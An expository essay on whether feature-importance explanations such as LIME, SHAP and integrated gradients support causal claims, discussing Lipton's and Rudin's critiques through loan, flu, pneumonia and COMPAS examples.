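# Can feature importance explanations capture causes? The arguments of Lipton, Rudin and Plumb, and the replies

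## What feature attribution computes and what a causal claim requires

Feature attribution, or feature importance, is a family of machine learning techniques that score how much each input contributed to a model's output. Most produce post-hoc explanations, in which a separate procedure computes the scores after the model is trained. Lenders can use the scores to explain refusals to applicants, and biologists can use them to pick genes for further testing. Readers often take a high score to mean that the feature caused something. Researchers disagree about when that reading is justified, partly because the feature could be a cause inside the model or in the world the data came from.

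Suppose a lender's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant gets a bar chart with one bar for each field on the form. The longest bar is for income. She might take this to mean that the model would have given her a better score if she had entered a higher income, which is a claim about the model. Or she might take it to mean that earning more makes people more likely to repay. That is a claim about borrowers, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the model.

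The chart may also fail to support either reading. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a refused applicant, aged 30, whose age looks important when the analyst enters it as a raw number. If the analyst groups ages into ranges instead, the importance of age changes, though nothing about the applicant has. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) works out how a lender could derive its refusal reasons from scores that compare the applicant with people who passed. The scores add up exactly to the gap between the applicant and that group, but this does not show that the lender chose a sensible group for comparison. A large score for a block of credit-card fields also does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

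### What the methods compute

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. LIME makes many copies of the input with parts switched off at random, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the original model f on each copy z and then fits a linear model g to the outputs, minimising the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the input. The coefficients of g, usually limited to a few features, are the explanation. A simple model used this way is called a surrogate model, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the original. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for fidelity near the input, and they concede that some models are so nonlinear even there that no linear surrogate will be faithful.

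SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The rule needs a value function v(S), which gives the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. With d features in all, forming the set N, the score of feature i is

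$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added to the features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering, so the Shapley value is the average of that change over all orderings.

Suppose a model with two features, income and debt, predicts a 70% chance of repayment for the average applicant and 20% for this one. The expected output is 40% if only her income is known and 60% if only her debt is known. Income therefore changes the output by −30 points if it is added first and by −40 if it is added after debt, and its score is the average, −35. Debt changes it by −10 or −20, so its score is −15. The two scores add up to the 50-point drop from 70% to 20%, and income has the longer bar.

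Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they sum to the prediction, they give nothing to a missing feature, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to make that feature count for more. But the proof takes v as given. An ordinary model cannot run with blank fields, so somebody has to choose a rule for filling them in. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) sum up this choice in their title, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Exact scores for d features also require 2^d evaluations of v, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Most software therefore samples the orderings or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

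Gradients take less computation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input moves by a tiny amount, and in a linear model it is the coefficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that the gradient can miss a feature's contribution once the output has levelled off. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, though x is the only reason the output is not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its actual and baseline values. The resulting scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

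Feature attributions also depend on the baseline, sometimes completely. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two inputs, evaluated at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Neither answer is an error, because they compare (1, 1) with different baselines.

Permutation importance describes a model over a whole dataset, so it cannot explain a single refusal. The analyst shuffles one column, such as income, among the applicants, leaves the other columns unchanged, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the score as the model's average loss with the column shuffled, divided by its ordinary loss. A score of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and a score of 1 means that the model does not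 rely on the feature at all. They warn that two models can predict about equally well and rely on quite different features, so a score that is right for one lender's model may be wrong for another's, even on the same data.

All of these procedures measure how a trained model's output responds to its inputs, either by altering the input values or by differentiating with respect to them. The real quantities that the inputs represent, such as a person's income, stay the same.

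### Observing a value and setting it

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine with a pressure gauge. Pressure in the boiler moves the needle, so the arrow runs from pressure to needle. If the gauge is working and the needle is at zero, an observer can infer that the pressure is low. But breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero neither changes the pressure nor reveals anything about it.

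These two situations have different notation. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after someone intervenes to set X to x. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into X, because X no longer depends on its usual causes.

Observing X and setting X also give different results when a third variable, called a confounder, affects both X and Y. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients, although the treatments work equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients are very ill and have a 20% chance of recovery, while the other half have an 80% chance. The doctor gives the expensive treatment to 90% of the very ill and 10% of the rest. Then 26% of the people on the expensive treatment recover,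 against 74% on the cheap one, so the expensive treatment looks much worse. But if every patient got the same treatment, 50% would recover, whichever treatment it was.

Both calculations average the recovery rate over levels of illness and differ only in the weights. The observational figure weights each level by how common it is among the patients who got the drug, and the interventional figure by how common it is among all patients. To make that correction, someone must have recorded how ill the patients were and known that illness belonged in the graph. If the confounder is hidden, the effect may be impossible to recover from the data, however much there is.

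The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions into three levels. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, illustrate them with a heated apartment. On the level of association, the question is how likely the apartment is to be warm, given that the heating is on. On the level of intervention, it is how likely the apartment is to get warm if someone turns the heating on. A counterfactual question looks back at what actually happened: how comfortable would the apartment have been if someone had kept the heating off? Information from one level does not in general settle questions on a higher one. (A "counterfactual explanation" of a model, meaning a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, is a different thing in spite of the name.)

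A model fitted to past loans treats repayment at the level of association, estimating how often people with a given set of answers on the form repaid. An applicant who asks whether she would have repaid on a higher salary is asking a counterfactual question, which is two levels up.

### Claims about the model and claims about the world

A lender can still find out how a model's inputs affect its output without a causal graph of the economy. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Normally the numbers are copies of the features, but anyone with access to the model can enter a different number and watch the output. Within that system the inputs are causes of the output. Janzing and colleagues stress that this holds whatever the causal relations outside the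 computer may be, even if the attribute the model predicts is a cause of the features.

A model-level causal claim is about how the model's output would change if its input changed. Anyone who can run the model can test such a claim by changing the input and running it again. A world-level causal claim is about how the real outcome would change if the real quantity changed, and testing it takes either an experiment or observational data with assumptions about the causal graph.

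Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. A good part of their apparent disagreement with Janzing and colleagues seems to depend on where the intervention happens. Overwriting the income field leaves every other field as it was, whereas raising a person's actual income will probably change her savings and debts as well, so the model receives several new numbers at once.

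A claim that is true of a model can be false of the world. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their credit score without changing their ability to repay. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a medical example in which even the sign of the score misleads. Eating a lot of carbohydrates gets a negative score in a prediction of diabetes, because a heavy breakfast accounts for a high blood-sugar reading and so makes the reading weaker evidence of disease. A larger carbohydrate entry does lower the predicted risk, but this doesn't show that a big breakfast protects anyone. The scores alone cannot rule that out, and readers reject the idea because they already know something about breakfast and blood sugar.

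A cause can also receive little or no attribution. If a lender leaves income off the form, income cannot be an input to the model, even though borrowers still use it to pay their instalments. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) examines a model trained on real US mortgage records to predict which applications lenders denied. SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points to race. A causal analysis of the same records estimated the direct effect of race at 1.9 points, a conservative lower bound, and found another 6.1 points of indirect effect through variables such as the debt-to-income ratio and the credit score.

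*Decomposing Discrimination* treats the gap as a failure of SHAP. A milder verdict is possible, because the figures measure different things. The SHAP figure describes a model that takes debt and credit score as separate inputs, and SHAP attributes part of the prediction to each. The causal figures describe lenders' decisions and are only as reliable as the causal graph behind them. Still, by the paper's numbers, someone who took 0.8 points as the whole effect of race on mortgage denials would be off by a factor of ten.

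Under strict enough conditions, feature attribution claims and causal claims coincide. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, measure a feature's effect on a model by switching the feature from 0 to 1, holding the other inputs fixed, and averaging the change in output over a dataset. In general, a non-zero result does not prove that the feature causes the outcome in the world. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, its prediction will change when the sales figure changes, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

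But Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The model must reproduce the true conditional probabilities exactly, the independences in the data must match those in the causal graph, no variable can be missing, and no input can be an effect of the outcome. The average for ice cream would then be zero, since hot weather would have to be among the inputs. Cheng and colleagues rule out the causal reading altogether if the data lack a direct cause and have no cause or effect of it that could stand in for it. This is probably true of loan data, since the form doesn't record the redundancy or divorce that will stop the payments next year.

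The three critics differ over which of these claims is doubtful. Lipton doubts the inference from associations a model has learned to causes of the real outcome. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, questions an earlier step, whether a post-hoc explanation correctly describes what the model computes. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, are more hopeful about explaining the model but make no claim about the world. They regard a local explanation as a checkable answer to a causal question about the model's response. Lipton's doubt would remain even if every explanation passed that check.

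## Lipton's argument that learned associations need not be causes

Causality is a small part of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton, then a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, was mainly objecting to papers that called their models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. He grouped the reasons people gave for wanting interpretable models into five: trust, causality, transfer to new conditions, usefulness to human decision-makers, and fairness. He thought that in each case people wanted something that the model's training objective left out.

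Lipton argues that supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes, directly optimises only for association, so the model can use any pattern that helps predict the outcome. An unobserved third factor could always be responsible for that pattern. Methods exist for inferring causes from observational data, but Lipton notes that they tend to need strong assumptions about the world. In his 2018 revision of the paper, he added that practitioners don't use these methods much, especially on large and complex datasets.

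The revision also gives a toy example in which basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of photographs. An image classifier might then label everything orange a basketball. It would still do well on photographs held back for testing, because they come from the same set.

Both versions give a more realistic example, a linear model of flu risk. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. He gives no figures, but suppose half of a population is frail. Without the vaccine, 20% of frail people and 4% of the others catch flu, and the vaccine halves both rates. Doctors vaccinate 90% of the frail and 10% of the others. Then 9.2% of vaccinated people catch flu, against 5.6% of unvaccinated people. A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight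 of +3.6 percentage points. Adding frailty as a feature changes the weight to −6 points.

Neither model contains a mistake. The +3.6 correctly describes the association between flu and vaccination in this population, but it would be a bad reason to refuse the vaccine.

Adding every available feature, or choosing the features that predict best, wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the analyst also has everyone's antibody levels, measured after the vaccinations, and the vaccine works entirely by raising them. Adding antibody levels to the model would improve its predictions and push the weight on vaccination to about zero, though the vaccine still halves everyone's risk. To choose the right features, the analyst has to know from something other than fitting the model that frailty affects who gets vaccinated and that vaccination affects antibody levels.

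### The pneumonia model

Lipton took another medical example from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the project's methods learned if–then rules from patient records, including one that a history of asthma meant a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their risk low.

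The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have fixed that, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks would then recommend sending them home too.

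So the researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could see the negative weight and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used records of 9,847 patients to train a more accurate model that people could still read, with a separate graph for each feature's contribution. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. In all of these cases, people could see the pattern in the readable model, but they needed medical knowledge to recognize that something was wrong with it.

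The asthma case doesn't fit Lipton's argument about causality very well, because that argument is about hidden common causes, and if the treatment story is right, there isn't one here. Asthma led to intensive care, which led to survival. Under the admission policy of the time, asthma did lower a pneumonia patient's risk of death, though indirectly. It would be a mistake to expect this to continue after the policy changed. Lipton discusses the case under transfer to new conditions, which seems like the right place for it. But the case also shows that a question like "does asthma lower the risk?" has no answer until somebody specifies what happens to the treatment.

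The treatment explanation is itself a causal hypothesis. Lipton stated it as fact in 2016 but added "presumably" in the 2018 revision. (The revision also says that raising one's credit limits *may* change one's ability to repay, while the original said it does not, but this could be an editing slip.) Some caution is reasonable, because the same association appears in other studies. *Impact of chronic respiratory diseases on re-intubation rate in critically ill patients* reports lower mortality for asthmatics among patients who were all already in intensive care, even after adjustment for age. It also cites similar findings in flu patients, which researchers have suggested could be due to early admission, milder illness and a quick response to treatment. The 1990s researchers may still have been right about their own hospitals.

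### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides the proposed ways to make models interpretable into transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model could be transparent if a person can step through its whole calculation, if each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or if the training algorithm comes with guarantees. Post-hoc explanations, which often don't show how the model works, include written justifications, pictures, lists of similar cases, and local approximations such as LIME.

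In 2016 Lipton was fairly favourable to post-hoc explanations. He thought a diagnosis model could help a doctor by pointing to similar patients, even if this revealed nothing about how the model worked. People's explanations are much the same, since someone may reach a decision by one process and later explain it by quite a different one. But he worried that developers would optimise explanations to satisfy their audience and, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

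The division between transparency and post-hoc explanation matters little for causality. Lipton uses the vaccination weight in his discussion of transparency to warn that weights can seem intuitive and still be fragile. Anyone can read the +3.6 directly from the model, and a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation would give the same number. Lipton (2017) is blunter in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, where he complains that people blame the opacity of neural networks for problems that all supervised learning shares. He answers "decidedly not" to the question of whether a linear model explains what dynamics in the world it depends on, and says that linear models also fail to separate essential correlations from spurious ones.

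Lipton thinks scientists can still interpret models in the hope of finding hypotheses to test by experiment. He cites researchers who used regression trees to look for clues about how physiological signals relate to emotional states. He grants that linear models seem to have the better record in studying nature, although he knows of no theoretical reason for it. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results. Such a system can learn what its own actions cause, but only by experimenting on the world, which may do real damage.

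### What the argument rules out

Lipton claims that learned associations aren't guaranteed to be causal, so we can't infer a cause from a high importance score. It doesn't follow that a score can never equal an effect. His own first examples of associations, thalidomide with birth defects and smoking with lung cancer, are both causal.

In the invented flu population, the weight of −6 is exactly the average effect of the vaccine, which lowers the risk of flu by 10 points for frail people and by 2 points for everyone else. If officials had assigned the vaccine by lottery, 6% of vaccinated people and 12% of unvaccinated people would have caught flu, and the model with vaccination as its only feature would also have had a weight of −6. The algorithm, objective and feature would be the same as before, and only the way people came to be vaccinated would differ. So the fact that supervised learning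 optimises for association can't be the whole reason for doubt. Much depends on how the data arose and on what the analyst can safely assume about that. The general conditions under which attributions match real effects are strict, as the theorem of Cheng and colleagues has already suggested.

Causal inference needs strong assumptions, but anyone who reads an ordinary feature score as a causal effect makes assumptions of the same kind without stating them. The need for assumptions is therefore not a reason to prefer feature scores.

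Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define causality in a way that could in principle be tested: when someone perturbs an input and the model predicts a change in the output, that change will occur in the real system. The flu model without frailty fails this test because it predicts that vaccination raises the risk. The model with frailty passes for the population as a whole but fails for individuals, since it predicts a 6-point drop for everyone and nobody's risk drops by 6 points. This is a problem for local explanations, which are supposed to be about individuals.

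Doshi-Velez and Kim list causality, along with fairness, privacy and reliability, among the qualities that explanations can help people check. An explanation that conflicts with known causes can expose a problem with the model, which is roughly what happened with the asthma rule. Lipton warns about trying to discover causes from a model, whereas the doctors who objected to the asthma rule already knew something about causes and used the rule to catch a dangerous model. Their use is safer because the explanation only has to describe the model correctly, though Rudin doubts that post-hoc explanations reliably do so.

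### Later versions of the argument

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, sharpen the argument. Machine learning researchers often complain that models rely on "spurious" patterns, but standard statistics has no way to separate spurious associations from genuine ones. Causality does: an association is spurious if it comes from confounding and not from a direct or indirect causal path. (By this definition the asthma association would not be spurious, if the treatment story is right.)

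They then tried to add the missing causal knowledge to the data by paying crowd workers to rewrite film reviews, making positive ones negative and negative ones positive with no unnecessary changes. A neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, where guessing would get about half. A network trained only on the rewritten reviews classified 89.1% of those correctly but only 62.5% of the originals. Training on both sets raised accuracy to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the rewritten reviews. In the combined set, every film appeared with both verdicts, so its genre no longer helped to predict the verdict. This shows that people can supply the causal knowledge that the associations lack. However, the method depends on workers who can tell what makes a review positive and can change it, and nobody can change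 whether a patient has asthma in this way.

Lipton's later teaching puts more weight on theory. In the talk *Interpretability*, Lipton (2019) says that natural scientists traditionally fitted models to estimate quantities that a theory had already proposed. The meaning of a fitted number depended on that theory and on their method of collecting data, and modern predictive models often come with neither. Lipton and Chai's lecture slides, *“Interpretable” Machine Learning*, also criticize attribution methods. The only fact about a model f at an exact point x is its output f(x), so any further explanation must describe how f behaves on other inputs. LIME, SHAP and other attribution methods each use some other inputs, but Lipton and Chai see no coherent argument for why those are the relevant ones. This criticism goes beyond the 2016 argument because it casts doubt on claims about the model as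 well as claims about the world.

By 2022 Lipton was telling a reporter that "most of today's explainable A.I. is nonsense". In *What’s wrong with “explainable A.I.”*, Kahn (2022) reports that many radiologists had asked Lipton for help with hospital systems whose explanations made no sense or had little to do with what they wanted to know about an image. Vendors told him that doctors wouldn't trust the software without explanations, and he replied that maybe they shouldn't trust it. These remarks to a journalist are not a developed argument, and they concern usefulness more than causality.

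Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, build on a different part of the 2016 paper, the charge that the field never formulated its problem. They want anyone who proposes an explanation method to specify whether it explains the model's prediction or the real outcome, whether it does so by the model's inputs or by the real quantities behind them, and whether the link is an association or a cause. They consider causal explanations more desirable but harder to establish. This is hardest for real outcomes, since no actual patient can be both vaccinated and unvaccinated.

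On this view, the +3.6 correctly describes the prediction and becomes an error only when someone presents it as a claim about flu. Freiesleben and König reject the idea that explanation methods can be "wrong", since each method describes some formal aspect of the model. That seems fair as a point about the mathematics, but rather lenient toward anyone who presents the output as the reason for a diagnosis. They do say that if a method is meant to infer something about the process that generated the data, its developers should show in a simulation how well it does so. Developers know the causal structure of a simulation because they built it, but a scientist who uses a model to look for clues about a disease usually has no known causal structure to check the results against.

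## Rudin's argument that an explanation can misstate the model

In Lipton's flu example, people read the model correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the vaccine. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, worries about an earlier mistake, misunderstanding the model itself. She specifies that "explanation" in her paper refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks are usually too complicated, but even a short formula is a black box if a company refuses to publish it.

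### The argument

Rudin's case against explaining black boxes goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does.
2. If it reproduced everything, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box.
3. So any explanation that people do need is wrong for some inputs.
4. People can't tell whether the explanation they have been given is one of the wrong ones, so they can't trust it, or the black box either.
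5. Even an explanation model that almost always makes the same predictions may get them from different features.
6. For high-stakes decisions, people should therefore use models that they can understand without a separate explanation.

Rudin adds that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Anyone who has both models can catch these errors by running them on the same applicant. If the black box rejects her and the explanation model accepts her, the lender knows not to use that explanation. But if both models reject her, the comparison doesn't show whether they do so for the same reasons. The argument therefore depends mostly on the point that the two models may use different features, which Rudin also considers more important.

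A copy that matched the black box on every possible input would be good enough for model-level causal claims, even if it calculated its outputs differently, because it would correctly predict the effect of any change to the form. But analysts usually measure fidelity on the people in some dataset. If everyone in the data with a high income also has low debts, a model that uses only income and a model that uses only debt can agree about all of them. The two models will disagree when someone changes only one of those fields.

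### COMPAS and race

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to be arrested again. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica news investigation of scores from Broward County, Florida, concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a regression that was part of the evidence. The reporters fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict which of them had a score of 5 or more. Its inputs were race, sex, age in three bands, the number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a score of 5 or more, after controlling for the other inputs.

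That figure applies to only one type of defendant. By ProPublica's coefficients, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later ones has an 18% chance of a higher score if he is white and a 26% chance if he is black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, so the black defendant is about 26% more likely to get a higher score.

Rudin treats the regression as an explanation model for COMPAS and objects that the reporters assumed COMPAS uses the same features. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in all of her datasets, so an explanation model could match COMPAS's predictions fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because someone is black, even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

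Suppose, for example, that a secret model labels everyone under 30 high-risk and everyone else low-risk. An analyst who has ages only in bands compares black and white defendants between 25 and 45. In that band, 45% of the black defendants and 30% of the white defendants are under 30, so the model labels those shares high-risk. The analyst reports that black defendants are 50% more likely to get the label, "controlling for age". But race isn't an input to the model, and the difference would disappear if the analyst controlled for exact age.

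Lipton's argument about learned associations also applies when an explanation models a black box instead of the world. Leaving out detail about age distorts the weight on race, just as leaving out frailty distorted the weight on vaccination.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. The manual's formula for the violence score multiplies age by a negative weight and adds several other terms. If the formula is right, and if the data include someone with the lowest possible risk on everything else at most ages, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve. According to the paper's 2018 preprint, the score for general reoffending falls by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 from there to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

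After subtracting this estimated effect of age, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history. They admit that only the designers of COMPAS could verify this. Their data contained none of the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use that go into the scores.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the manual's formula was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answer in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, "It is an equation!" They take Northpointe's reply as a sign that they were right about the curve.

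ProPublica's position is better than Rudin suggests. ProPublica told readers that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores, and that the company's secrecy kept the public from seeing what might be causing the disparity. Rudin and colleagues say in their preprint that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but ProPublica's regression used age bands. In the published version, they say only that ProPublica's assumptions about age disagree with the data.

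More precise ages might not have removed the difference between races either. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness. If the difference came from such items, it would be a real property of COMPAS, even though race is not an input. But ProPublica wrote that its test had "isolated the effect of race", which a regression without most of the model's inputs cannot do.

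ProPublica's other main finding doesn't involve a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants scored 5 or more. The reporters counted these cases directly, so the figures hold however COMPAS uses age. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, nevertheless concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age is just as unfair by ProPublica's definition. This suggests how the difference could arise even if a model doesn't use race, but the difference still harms people who would not have reoffended.

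Rudin also misdescribed COMPAS, the secret model. She wrote in her 2019 paper that it requires more than 130 factors, so if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company behind COMPAS, now called equivant, objects to the same figure and says that the vast majority of the 137 items are not predictors in the risk model. Rudin and colleagues later agreed that the violence score depends on at most 26 of them. With 26 items and the same error rate, about 23% of violence scores would rest on at least one mistyped item. Rudin and colleagues also acknowledge that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

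### Saliency maps and "summaries of predictions"

Rudin also objects to explanations that are accurate but leave out too much. Her example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. She shows that for one photograph of a Siberian husky, the map of the evidence for a husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for a transverse flute.

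A map like this may correctly show which pixels affect the network's output, but it doesn't show how the network uses them. Someone could use it to predict that covering the dog's face would change the output, but not to explain why the network scores "husky" above "flute". Rudin also complains that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't learn that the map for a wrong label would have looked just as convincing.

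She suggests that researchers stop using the word "explanation" for approximations to a black box's predictions. Many methods produce "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends", and she thinks those names would mislead fewer people. The change would help in the COMPAS case. Read as a summary of predictions, ProPublica's regression correctly shows that black defendants in the data tended to get higher scores than white defendants with similar records, but it does not show why.

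### Models that people can read

The alternative is to build an interpretable model, which for Rudin usually means a model whose form is restricted so that people can use it or so that it obeys what they already know about the subject. One of her examples comes from CORELS, an algorithm that looks for short lists of if–then rules. From the Broward County data it produced this complete model:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
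- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS chooses the list that minimises the fraction of training cases misclassified plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are hard for computers in general, but CORELS found the best list for these data in under a minute. According to Rudin, the list's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

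Anyone can check a model-level causal claim about this list without a computer. The list predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old man with four prior offences. It would still predict an arrest if he had three, because the rule for people aged 21 to 23 would then apply, but not if he had one. A single importance score for prior offences wouldn't show this. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend that courts use the list, but they point out that people can criticise it because they can see what it computes.

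Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and correct problems with the data. In a 2018 competition on credit risk, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and one she had helped to build won a prize.

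She offers a general reason to expect this. A dataset often allows many different models that are all close to the best achievable accuracy, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. In the 2019 paper, she only suspects, from experience, that such sets are often large. Rudin and co-authors return to the theme in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) is also about it. It is harder to say what an interpretable model would be when the features are pixels. Rudin's example for images is a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing its parts with typical parts from the training pictures, and it is roughly as accurate as an ordinary network.

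If an interpretable model is just as accurate, even a small risk of a misleading explanation is hard to justify. I think this argument is stronger than the claim that explanations must be wrong, and Rudin's policy proposal depends on it. She suggests that governments could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods are.

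### Partial explanations can be true

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for surrogate models, because a surrogate makes a prediction for every input and is wrong wherever that prediction differs from the black box's. But an explanation can also describe just one part of a model's behaviour, and that description can be true even though it leaves things out.

Rudin gives a good example in an appendix. A lender's model refuses anyone who meets at least one of three conditions: a short credit history and at least one bad past trade; at least four bad past trades; or a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. The lender can tell an applicant that it refused her because she had four bad trades. That is true, and four bad trades are enough for a refusal, but the explanation leaves out most of the model. With three bad trades she might still have been refused,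 since she may also have a short credit history.

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) defines explaining as describing one or more facts so that a person can understand something related to them. The facts about a neural network include its parameters and gradients. Gradients are properties of the original network, so an explanation that describes them doesn't require fitting a second model.

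The same is true when an analyst queries the model directly. If she raises the income entry by $10,000 and the predicted chance of repayment goes from 20% to 30%, she has learned exactly what that change does for that applicant. The 90% argument doesn't apply, because there is no second model to disagree with the first. Nor can this sort of test give any credit to race if race is not an input. (Outsiders couldn't do this with COMPAS, since they had old scores and no access to the software.)

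An analyst who reduces many such results to one number per feature can reintroduce errors. Rudin's term "summary statistics" fits the loan example from the start, where income's Shapley value of −35 was a correct average, but adding income never changed the expected output by exactly 35 points.

Simple, true statements about a complicated model can also be hard to find. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites proofs that producing explanations that are both interpretable and faithful to the predictions is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. Oh still defends approximate explanations, because scientists learn from simplified models all the time. Since an interpretable model also simplifies the world, Oh sees no difference in principle between accepting such a model and accepting a simplified account of a black box.

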